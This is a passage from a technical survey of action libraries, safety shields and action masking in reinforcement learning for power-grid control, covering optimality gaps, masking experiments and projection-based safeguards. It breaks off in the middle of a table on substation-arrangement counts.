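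In the earlier example of the strained grid, the best action was worth 9.8 and waiting about 5.4, so without switching, $\delta$ in the strained state is about 4.4. The grid stays strained with probability 0.5 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the expected sum is $4.4\times(1+0.45+0.45^2+\dots)\approx8$, which is the whole gap in value. The cruder bound gives $4.4/0.1=44$, although no state in that example is worth more than 10.

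### A rare fault that the library cannot fix

The cruder bound becomes far worse when the loss is large but rare. Suppose a grid controller earns a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A fault occurs with probability 0.001 per step. One action in the full action space repairs it at once, with no loss of reward. The library lacks that action, so a controller restricted to the library earns no further reward once a fault occurs.

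With the full action space, the value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. With the library, it satisfies $V=1+0.99\times0.999\,V$, which gives about 91. The loss is 9% on average, but 100% once the fault occurs.

In normal operation $\delta$ is 0, and in the fault state it is 100. The expected sum along the path of $g$ gives the correct loss of 9, because it counts the fault as often as it happens. The bound $\max\delta/(1-\gamma)$ gives $100/0.01=10{,}000$, a hundred times the most that can be lost, because it counts the worst loss at every step even though that loss can happen only once.

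Making the fault rarer improves the average but does not make the fault less serious. The table uses the 28-day scenarios (8,064 five-minute steps) common in grid research.

| Chance of the fault per step | Average return lost | Chance of the fault within 28 days | Return lost once it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 8% | 100% |

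In the first row, a controller that keeps 91% of the best return is almost certain to fail within a month. Discounting explains much of this contrast, since a reward one day ahead counts for only about 6% of an immediate one. A controller can therefore have a high average return and still fail completely in unusual scenarios, which is where Malik expects a fixed list of actions to do worst.

Kakade and Langford describe the same weakness in training. Average performance hardly responds to improvements in unlikely states, even when a near-optimal policy needs those improvements. They propose starting some training episodes in states the agent would seldom reach by itself. The same approach works for testing a library. If an episode starts with the fault, the return is 0 with the library and 100 with the full action space.

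A sampled library also tends to miss rare cases. Zhou and Mannor compare the designer to a pharmacist deciding which medicines to stock. Their algorithm draws $K$ random environments (the patients), finds the best action for each state in each environment, and keeps those actions. If a kind of environment has probability $p$, the algorithm fails to sample it with probability $(1-p)^K$. For $p=0.001$, a thousand samples miss it 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000. Zhou and Mannor prove that the expected loss from such omissions is small when $K$ is large enough, but this loss is averaged over patients, so the library could still contain no medicine for a rare disease.

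### Actions that are useful only in sequence

Vetting actions one at a time can reduce return as well as safety. Suppose a line is overloaded and the controller can rearrange one substation per step. Action A rearranges one substation and action B rearranges another. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the line stays in service while overloaded. Each step that ends without an overload earns 1, any other step earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

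| Actions taken so far | Line loading | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0 |
| A only | 1.08 | 0 |
| B only | 1.06 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 1 |

A reviewer who simulates actions A and B separately for one step sees that each increases the loading, and rejects both. But taking them one after the other permanently relieves the line. That sequence gives a reward of 0 in the first step and 1 in every later step, so its value is $0.9\times10=9$. Without A and B, the controller can only wait, which has a return of 0, so the optimality gap is 9.

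Building the library up one action at a time fails in the same way. Adding A or B alone does not raise the best return, so a search for the best single addition gives no reason to add either. Removing actions one at a time can also mislead. If a second pair, C and D, also relieves the line, removing any one of the four leaves the best return unchanged, and a designer who tests each removal separately could conclude that all four are unnecessary.

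Ranking actions by $Q^*$ instead of by immediate loading would keep A, because $Q^*$ includes what the controller can do afterwards. But $Q^*$ is calculated with the full action space available at every later step. If the library contains A and waiting but not B, $\delta$ is 0 at the start, since A is a best first move. After A the controller can only wait, and $\delta$ is 1 at every step from then on. These losses add up to $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, so the gap is still 9 despite the zero loss at the start. The bound $\max\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is 10, which is close to the actual gap here because the loss recurs at every step after the first.

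### Options and macro-actions

One remedy is to put the whole sequence into the library as a single entry. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a general form for such entries, called options. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For instance, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. A fixed sequence such as "A, then B" is a macro-action, although some researchers use that word for any option.

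A library containing waiting and "A, then B" has a value of 9 at the start, so it loses nothing there. A reviewer who simulates the entry to its end also sees the benefit, but has to check the intermediate state too, where the loading is 1.08.

A controller can also lose return if it must finish every sequence it starts. Suppose another line fails after A in one case out of ten, and B would then cause a blackout. A controller that chooses each action separately could stop after A, but one committed to the full sequence would go on to B. Sutton and colleagues showed that a controller can do better than its plan by interrupting an option when another choice has become more valuable. With a vetted library, the controller would then leave a sequence at a point where the reviewers may not have expected it to end.

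Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, point out that adding options to the ordinary actions keeps the optimal policy available, while replacing the ordinary actions with options may not. Their own method divides the states into regions, such as the rooms of a maze, and lets a robot choose a new option only when it enters a room. This makes the problem much smaller but rules out some behaviour, so they also set out conditions under which the loss in performance stays below a chosen limit. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives related bounds for options that work on a simplified set of states.

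More computation does not remove this loss. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) describes a planner that estimates the value of each macro-action by simulation. Extra simulations make the estimates more accurate, but the planner still searches only policies built from its macro-actions, and the best of these may be much worse than the optimal policy.

A hierarchy of decisions need not remove any actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) divides each decision on a 14-substation grid into three: whether to act, which substation to change, and how to arrange it. The lower two levels cover every controllable substation and all its configurations, so only the rule for when to act can create an optimality gap. On the paper's hardest task, the agent that learned both lower levels outperformed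 all the others, including those that chose the arrangement greedily. One would expect this if some arrangements help only later, though the comparison does not isolate this cause.

### Why a smaller library can produce a better controller

All of this concerns the best possible policy, but training usually stops short of it. If $\hat\pi_L$ is the policy that an agent has learned with the library, its total loss has two parts:

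$$V^*-V_{\hat\pi_L}=\underbrace{(V^*-V_L^*)}_{\text{optimality gap}}+\underbrace{(V_L^*-V_{\hat\pi_L})}_{\text{learning shortfall}}.$$

With the full action space, the optimality gap is zero, but the learning shortfall may be larger. Suppose the best possible return with the full action space is 100 and the agent learns a policy worth 80. With a library, the best return might be 95 and the learned policy worth 90. The restricted agent does better by 10 despite an optimality gap of 5. Comparing only the learned policies does not measure this gap, so a good score for a small library is not evidence that it includes every useful action.

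An agent with a smaller library needs less exploration. A million trials in one state allow 20,000 per action with 50 actions, but only about 15 with 66,810. The difference can be much greater when a reward requires many correct choices in succession. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that acts at random in a row of 50 states needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. By the same calculation, it needs about 2,450 if the designer removes one of the two leftward actions. The optimality gap is zero because the two leftward actions have the same effect.

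A small library also makes the value estimates more accurate, because each action gets more trials. With fewer actions, there are fewer chances for a poor one to look good by luck, so an agent that trusts the highest estimate is less easily misled. If all actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2.

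Zhou and Mannor put both parts into one formula for the simplest case, a problem with a single state. A standard learning method that plays $N$ rounds with a library of $|L|$ actions has a total expected loss of at most

$$C\sqrt{|L|\,N\log N}+N\times(\text{average gap per round}),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term is the cost of learning, which grows more slowly than $N$, while the cost of missing actions grows in proportion to $N$. A small library therefore tends to be better early on and worse in the long run. Take a full space of 10,000 actions, a library of 100, an average gap of 0.05 per round and $C=1$. The upper limit for the library stays below the limit for the full space until about 58 million rounds. Upper limits do not give the actual losses, and Zhou and Mannor note that the number of actions can matter less when the agent knows which ones resemble each other.

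### Removing actions that could not have helped

The ideal restriction would remove only actions that no optimal policy needs, speeding up learning without lowering the best achievable performance. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, try to build shields that do this. They define an action as non-permissible in a state if it cannot lead to the best expected return. They assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest reward in the system, and conclude that unsafe actions are never optimal, so a shield can block both unsafe and unhelpful actions without changing the best policy.

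If ordinary rewards can be negative, assuming that failure has the lowest reward is not enough to prove that blocking unsafe actions preserves the optimal policy. Suppose a blackout gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, while running the grid gives −1 per step. The blackout has the lowest reward, but with $\gamma=0.99$, running the grid forever gives a total discounted reward of −100, so the optimal policy is to cause the blackout immediately. Blocking the blackout is obviously right, but it changes the optimal policy. The argument works if every safe step earns at least zero, the failure reward is no higher than zero, and some safe course of action does better than failing. It also covers only deterministic systems, where each action has one possible outcome. In a random system, an action with a small risk of failure can be optimal if it usually earns a high reward.

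Politowicz and colleagues tested simple shields that they wrote by hand:

- In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the shield blocked pushes that would make the pole tip further once it was past 3 degrees. The agent reached the best performance in 200 episodes, while the same learner without a shield had not done so after 500.
- In a driving simulator, the shield stopped a car more than halfway to the edge of the road from steering towards that edge. The agent found a solution in 40 episodes, and the unshielded one needed significantly more.
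- In the video game FlappyBird, it stopped the bird from flying away from the gap in the pipes. Training took 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750, which saved more than 20 hours.

Their shields also led to better final performance than two alternatives, one computed from a safety game and one that simulated future steps with a model. But in FlappyBird, the agent with the model-based shield learned faster than all the others before levelling off. The comparison in the driving task is uneven because the game-based shield was limited to five steering actions instead of a continuous range.

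Some of the gain must come from the knowledge in the rules. A rule against flying away from the gap gives the agent information about how to play as well as about what is dangerous. The rules also block actions that are permissible under the definition. For example, a car that steers outwards for a moment can still recover and earn the full reward, but blocking that action need not reduce the reward, because steering inwards is just as good and the agent needs only one best action in each state.

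### When a restriction costs nothing

A library loses no performance from a given starting state exactly when some optimal policy can run from that state using only library actions. This follows from the performance difference lemma. No term in its sum is negative, so the total is zero only if the policy takes a best action in every state it reaches. The library may lack the best action in states that the optimal policy never reaches. But a learned policy makes mistakes, and a mistake can take it to one of those states. To avoid any loss from every starting state, the library must have $\delta(s)=0$ in every state.

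Some actions, such as exact duplicates, are redundant in every state and can be removed without losing performance. Zhou and Mannor describe a broader case, in which each action is a point in space and its value is a linear function of its position. An action halfway between two others then has the average of their values, so it cannot be better than both. The designer can discard all such intermediate points and keep only the corners, although a rounded set of actions has infinitely many corners. Keeping a close substitute for every action leaves a small loss, but the number of substitutes grows quickly with the number of features. Covering ten independent features at a spacing of 0.1 takes on the order of $10^{10}$ actions.

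A shield should usually be compared with the best safe policy. Suppose the best unrestricted policy has a return of 100, the best policy that obeys the safety rule has a return of 95, and the best policy that also stays within the library has a return of 88. The safety rule reduces the return by 5, and the library reduces it by another 7. A shield that blocks only what the rule requires causes no loss beyond the first 5.

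Shields for absolute safety can achieve this because, as Heck and colleagues note, they never block a controller that is already safe. This assumes that the model behind the shield is exact. For example, the shield for the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues allows for an inflow of up to 6 litres in three seconds. If the inflow never exceeded 4.5 litres in that time, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, and the shield would be blocking useful actions.

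When the rule permits some total risk, a shield that tracks a violation budget can also avoid any extra loss. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the best policy such a shield allows achieves the highest return possible within the risk limit, provided the shield uses the exact minimum risk of each state. If it uses a close upper estimate instead, the return is close to the highest possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the result to systems with uncertain probabilities. Their shield can exclude a policy that is safe under the true probabilities but unsafe under others in the range it allows for. The resulting loss of return shrinks as more data narrow that range.

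## Experiments on masking, replacing and correcting actions

Restricting an agent's actions can change how well it learns the best policy, even when the restriction still allows that policy. The effect depends on whether the software masks forbidden actions or corrects the agent's choice afterwards. Researchers have compared these methods mostly in games and on small control tasks, where a program can work out exactly which actions are allowed.

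### How a mask changes the learning signal

A policy network gives each action a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $l_1,\dots,l_n$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

To mask an action, the software replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. Suppose three actions have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the second action changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0 and 0.12.

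The mask also changes what the agent learns. PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ after each action in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. If the agent takes the first action and earns a return of 1, the gradient for the three logits is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09) without the mask. The chosen action becomes more likely and the others less so. With the mask, the gradient is (0.12, 0, −0.12), so the masked action's logit receives no push in either direction.

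Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the gradient of a masked policy is still a proper policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The proof does not imply that the same network would act well without its mask, or that the mask forbids the right actions.

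Methods that learn $Q$-values need a different change. Their update uses the highest $Q$-value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues take that maximum over only the actions allowed there. Otherwise the agent would value a state for an action it could never take.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks against penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point whenever a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, and a return of 40 counted as solving the task. They trained PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting.

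Larger maps have more invalid actions. Each command specifies a unit by its location, and usually only two locations hold a unit that the agent can command. A random location is therefore valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map, but only one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes. The penalty column shows the best result among penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per invalid action.

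| Map | With mask | Share of training needed to solve the task with mask | Best with a penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 9% | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 11% | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 11% | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 18% | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty above zero stopped choosing invalid units but harvested almost nothing. The largest penalty discouraged exploration so much that its agents earned nothing even on the smallest map. With four seeds, small differences would mean little, but a gap between 40 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

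Agents trained with a mask still collected some resources without it, but on the three larger maps they selected an invalid unit about 130 to 165 times per game. In µRTS, an invalid command only wastes a step. Removing a mask that keeps a power grid controller from overloading lines could do real damage, so the µRTS result does not justify treating such a mask as a temporary training aid.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a naive version, which sampled actions from the masked probabilities but calculated the gradient from the unmasked ones. Agents trained this way solved the small maps, and on the 4×4 map they learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But the policy changed drastically between updates, which PPO is meant to prevent, and on the 24×24 map the agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task.

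### Why penalties suppress useful actions

Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that masking is legitimate, but does not explain why training without it goes so badly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent must walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is impossible in the corridor, so every attempt there makes the action less likely. Because the same network parameters also set the probabilities at the staircase, the agent may have almost no chance of trying to descend by the time it arrives.

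Their theorem puts a limit on that chance. It assumes that all $n$ actions start out equally likely and that the action is clearly worse than some valid alternative in every state visited so far. It also assumes that the network represents the staircase similarly to those earlier states. After $T$ updates, the probability of the action at the staircase $s^*$ is at most

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

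where $K_T$ is the accumulated downward push. With 50 actions and $K_T=5$, the limit falls from 2% to about 0.013%, so the agent would need more than 7,000 visits, on average, to try the action once. A bonus for random behaviour, known as entropy regularisation, softens the effect but makes learning less efficient. A mask avoids it, because an action that is masked in the corridor receives no push there.

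The proof covers networks whose logits are a linear function of fixed features. Zabounidis and colleagues checked the similarity condition in deep networks and found correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the relevant states, enough for the effect to occur.

The result is relevant to rare faults. A switching action that helps only after an unusual fault is worse than other actions in nearly every state a grid agent encounters during training. If the mask removes only unsafe actions, this action remains available in normal operation, and training could suppress it in much the same way. The agent would then hardly ever use it, even though the library contains it and it is the right action for the fault.

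A second explanation, in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), concerns noise. Whether an action is permitted in a state is fixed, while rewards vary by chance. A penalty mixes the two, so the agent has to learn from noisy averages what a mask would specify directly. In *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, the agent receives the list of permitted moves as part of the state, and a move outside the list brings a fixed penalty and ends the game. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy becomes the same as under a hard mask. However, this result describes only the optimal policy, and in µRTS the largest penalty produced the worst learning.

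One drawback of masks is that the agent never has to learn which actions are invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions are valid, while still using the true mask during training. In tests on the survival game Craftax and the dungeon game MiniHack, the performance of agents without this extra training collapsed when the mask was removed. Agents that used their own predictions as a mask scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask. A 2% loss is small for a game, but a predicted mask carries no safety guarantee, and its mistakes matter most for actions that are rarely valid and seldom appear in training.

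### Masking, replacing and projecting compared

Masking is simple for a discrete library, because the software can delete unsafe entries from a list. Many controllers instead choose a number from a continuous range. Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW, but only rates between −2 and 2 kW are currently safe. The table shows what each method does with an unsafe proposal of 4 kW and a safe one of 1 kW.

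| Method | Proposal of 4 kW | Proposal of 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, by rescaling the whole range | 1.6 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −2 to 2 kW | 1 kW |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback of zero | 0 kW | 1 kW |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 2 kW | 1 kW |

Krasowski and colleagues devised the rescaling as a form of masking for continuous actions. It changes safe proposed actions as well as unsafe ones, and it works only if the safe range is a box with the same centre as the full range. Any other safe range must be reduced to such a box, which excludes some safe actions.

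The experiments compared methods for masking, replacing and correcting actions on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a small quadrotor hovering at a set point. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane, with six state variables, two controls and random disturbances of limited size. All methods used the same safety check. Five learning algorithms were trained with ten random seeds each and then tested over 30 episodes.

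All the protected agents had a violation rate of zero. Without protection, the rate on the quadrotor task was 0.94 for continuous PPO, 0.95 for TD3, 0.96 for SAC, 0.20 for a deep Q-network and 0 for discrete PPO. (TD3 and SAC are two common algorithms for continuous actions.) The discrete PPO result comes from 30 test episodes, so it doesn't guarantee that later episodes would be free of violations.

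The next table gives average rewards on the quadrotor task, where values closer to zero are better. Percentages show how often the safeguard changed the agent's action. The table omits this percentage for masking because the study measured it differently.

| Algorithm | No safeguard | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
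| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement performed best during training and intervened least. But each of the three methods came first in one row of the table, and the spread of results was often as large as the differences between methods. On the pendulum, most methods ended with nearly the same reward and no interventions, so it is hardly useful for comparing them.

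Krasowski and colleagues ran into two practical problems with projection in these experiments. Small numerical errors sometimes meant that the search for the nearest safe action found no solution, so the system still needed a fallback. The nearest safe action also lies on the edge of the safe range, which tends to leave fewer safe options at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe options remained.

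The best replacement also depends on the task. In an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), a fixed fallback outperformed random safe actions. On the quadrotor, the fallback was better with continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) and worse with discrete PPO (−0.34 against −0.13). Krasowski and colleagues also describe a driving study by Wang (2022), in which an agent using a mask over three actions reached the goal less often than one using projection over a continuous range. They suspect that three actions were too coarse a choice. If so, the shortfall came from the action list, and a different mask would not have fixed it.

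### What the agent learns from a replacement

Besides crediting or punishing a blocked proposal, the training software can record the action the shield carried out instead. Suppose a grid agent proposes opening line 3, the shield replaces this with doing nothing, and the step earns a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues tested four ways to record such a step. The table applies them to this example. It also gives their quadrotor results for random replacement, again with the share of steps in which the shield intervened.

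| Record | Example | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | "open line 3" earned 1 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 0.5 | "open line 3" earned 0.5 | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Executed action | "do nothing" earned 1 | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Executed action and penalised proposal | both of the above | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |

Recording the executed action worked well for TD3 but badly for PPO, whose agents ended up proposing unsafe actions in 82% of steps. PPO is an on-policy method, so it assumes that its training data came from the current policy, but a randomly chosen replacement may be an action that the policy would almost never take. TD3 is off-policy and can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen.

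Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the best average results across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible. By the end of training, discrete PPO trained this way hardly ever proposed an unsafe action, although Könighofer and colleagues' Snake experiments show that a penalty does not always have this effect.

The penalty helps because it restores information that the correction removes. If the battery's safe limit is 2 kW, proposals of 3, 4 and 5 kW are all corrected to 2 kW and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 3 kW was closer to the limit than 5 kW. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A fixed fallback has the same effect when the agent chooses from a discrete list of actions, because every vetoed switching action earns the same reward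 as "do nothing".

Markgraf and colleagues studied two ways of building projection into training. Projection can be treated as part of the environment, so that the agent only experiences its consequences, or it can be the last layer of the policy network, with gradients calculated through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs, but aliasing did more harm in the second. In that design, the gradient vanishes in the direction of the correction, because changing the action from 4 to 3.9 kW still results in 2 kW. In the first design, a separate network that estimates values partly makes up for the lost gradient.

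With a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, the agent can learn that 3 kW is better than 5 kW. Markgraf and colleagues review earlier studies, including one with real quadrotors, which found that such penalties often work better than constant ones or none. With a suitable remedy, projection inside the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment on a range of tasks. Actions on a discrete list may have no meaningful distance between them, in which case only a constant penalty is available.

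### Choosing a replacement by its simulated return

Random actions and fixed fallbacks have in common that they ignore the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the replacement by simulating what would follow. Dyna-Q is an algorithm that learns a table of $Q$-values together with a model of its environment, and uses the model for extra practice. At each step, their shield works as follows:

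1. It checks whether the agent's preferred course of action stays safe over a short horizon, set by a number $N$. If so, the agent proceeds.
2. If not, the shield copies the $Q$-values of all states within reach.
3. It simulates many moves with the model, correcting every unsafe one, and updates the copy with the results.
4. The agent takes the best action according to the copy, with an occasional random choice to escape loops. A final safety check still applies.

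The agent then repeats the procedure from its new position. The original $Q$-values stay unchanged, so a temporary obstacle does not overwrite what the agent learned in training.

Jin and colleagues tested the shield in two grid worlds of at most 49 cells. The agent could move in four directions or stop. In the first world, a wall added after training blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate that had always been open stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the number of steps relative to the shortest safe path, averaged over six starting positions.

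| Method | New wall | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that always stops | never arrived | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new world | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The agent without a shield crashed in both worlds. The shield that always stops prevented the crash at the wall, but the agent then stayed there forever. Stopping worked at the gate only because the gate soon opened.

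The agent got around the wall once the shield looked one step further ahead, but this took more computation. Each step took 1.15 seconds with $N=1$ and 1.76 seconds with $N=2$, compared with 0.72 seconds for the retrained agent. The shield is guaranteed to find the best path only if its model is complete, its horizon covers every reachable state and nothing in the environment moves. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in these worlds. Avoiding all of them would leave the agent few places to go.

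The method depends on having several safe replacements to choose from. If "do nothing" is the only action the library offers in a dangerous state, simulating its return doesn't affect which action is chosen.

### Safe sets for continuous energy control

In many energy systems, the controller decides how much power a battery or generator should deliver. A finite list can't cover every possible value, so engineers compute the set of safe values for each state instead.

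Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, start from a robust controlled-invariant set $S$. From any state in $S$, some control keeps the system in $S$ whatever disturbance occurs within known limits. The safe controls in state $x$ are

$$\Omega(x)=\{u\in U:\ f(x,u,d)\in S\ \text{for every } d\in D\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state, $U$ is the range of possible controls and $D$ the range of disturbances. $S$ plays the same role as the winning region of a safety game, and $\Omega(x)$ the role of the shield's list of allowed actions.

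Suppose a battery holds between 0 and 10 kWh. In each step the controller can add or remove up to 2 kWh, and unpredictable demand can shift the level by up to 1 kWh either way. At 5 kWh, every action is safe. At 9.5 kWh, the controller must remove at least 0.5 kWh, and at 10 kWh, at least 1 kWh. If the controller could add or remove only 0.5 kWh per step, an unlucky run of demand would eventually push the battery past a limit from any starting level. There would be no invariant set, and no learning method could make the controller safe.

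Tabas and Zhang built the safe set into the policy network, so it can output only safe controls. They assume that the system is linear apart from a bounded error and that $S$ is a shape with flat sides. Any state in $S$ is a weighted mixture of its corners, and mixing safe controls for those corners with the same weights gives a safe control for that state. The network only has to choose the weights. This avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, but the mixtures do not include every safe control, so the method can exclude the best one.

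The test system was a single generator connected to a large grid, with a controllable power source beside it. Over 20 training runs, the new network kept the generator within its limits throughout. A conventional network penalized for violations kept breaking the limits, both during and after training. Tabas and Zhang left changes in the grid's topology to future work. Every topology action changes $f$, so a safe set computed for one arrangement of the grid may be wrong for the next.

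*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) presents a software tool that applies projection to larger systems. The tool derives the constraints automatically from a description of the grid. Its safeguard searches for the control closest to the agent's proposal that still allows a plan satisfying all constraints over a set horizon. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the correction.

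They tested it on a simulated rural network with 30 connection points and 14 households, about half of them with batteries. In one version each battery had its own agent, and in the other a single agent controlled everything. The table compares the energy costs of both versions with those of a conventional optimal controller over three ten-day periods. Negative costs are earnings.

| Period in 2016 | Optimal controller | Separate agents | Single agent |
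|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 42.90 | 48.90 | 48.88 |
| June | −9.97 | 4.57 | 5.95 |
| December | 283.25 | 294.72 | 294.94 |

The learned controllers cost more than the optimal controller in every period. The gap narrowed when forecasts were inaccurate, falling from 6.0 to 4.4 for the separate agents in spring. The optimal controller faced the same kinds of constraint, so the gap probably comes more from the agents' incomplete learning than from the safeguard's restrictions.

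On the day that Eichelbeck and colleagues show in detail, the separate agent for one household needed no corrections, while the safeguard corrected the single agent at every step. Training had made those corrections smaller but no less frequent, because the single agent also had to satisfy the power-flow constraints of the whole network. The safeguard therefore partly determined the schedule that the single agent carried out. The cost alone would not have shown this, which is a good reason to report intervention rates alongside returns.

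### Small tasks with known models

In most of these experiments, the safety check used an accurate model of the simulated system, including the limits of any disturbance, so zero violations means only that the researchers implemented the method correctly. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results should carry over, because engineers often describe complex systems with a simple model plus a margin for error. They also found that one step of their safety calculation requires too much computation for systems with many state variables.

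Six of the 47 provably safe methods in their 2023 review concerned power systems, and all six used simulators. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that constraints that hold in theory may fail in operation because of modelling errors and uncertain demand or renewable output. They found that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management.

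The tasks also differ from topology control in ways that affect the comparison of methods. For a quadrotor with two controls, there is a natural way to define the nearest safe action, but two substation arrangements that differ by one switch may have opposite effects. The µRTS maps have an enormous number of actions, but the rules of the game determine which are valid, so a mask does not have to predict their consequences. A grid mask has to simulate each switching action to find out whether it would overload a line.

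Checking a model during operation is a partial remedy for errors in it. Fulton and Platzer (2018), whose work Krasowski and colleagues review, combined an action mask for a car's cruise control with a monitor that compares each observed change with the model's predictions and detects behavior the model rules out. The designers still need a fallback for such behavior that does not depend on the same model.

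## How published grid controllers chose their action libraries

No rulebook lists the useful switching actions for a power grid, so every team that restricts its controller has to draw up its own list. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues compares how designers did this for 26 controllers published between 2019 and 2025. It is good evidence of common practice, but it can't establish that a library caused a controller's success, because the controllers also differ in their learning algorithms, activation thresholds and hand-written rules. For several controllers, the published documentation does not explain how the designers selected the actions.

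### Removing arrangements that are structurally unsound

Some substation arrangements are useless or dangerous in any weather and at any demand, and a designer can remove them by enumeration alone. In the substation with four lines, one generator and one load, 29 arrangements remain after removing mirror images and those that cut the generator or the load off from all four lines. Van der Sar and colleagues call this symmetry reduction. It was new in the 2019 competition and is now the default in Grid2Op.

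*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) applies a stricter rule, which requires every busbar in use to have at least two elements, including at least one line. This excludes the four arrangements in which a line is alone on a busbar, where its power cannot flow to any other element, and leaves 25. The survey calls this the N-0 reduction.

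The N-1 reduction requires at least two lines on every busbar in use. In the example, any of the four lines could be the only line on its busbar, and the generator and the load could each be on either side. Removing these $4\times2^2=16$ arrangements from the 29 leaves 13. One of the 13 is the undivided substation. The other 12 put two lines on each busbar, with three ways to pair the lines and four ways to place the generator and the load.

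For a substation with $e\ge3$ lines and $k$ other elements, the two stricter rules reduce the symmetry count $A_{\text{sym}}$ from the earlier formula to

$$A_{N\text{-}0}=A_{\text{sym}}-e,\qquad A_{N\text{-}1}=A_{\text{sym}}-2^k e.$$

Substations with one or two lines need small corrections. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) derived the last formula in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* and used it to reduce 178 actions to 73 on the 14-substation grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) also worked with 14 substations in *Learning to Run Power Networks* but started from 405 actions, including mirror images. The table compares the reported counts.

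| Grid | Symmetry reduction | N-0 reduction | N-1 reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example substation | 29 | 25 | 13 |
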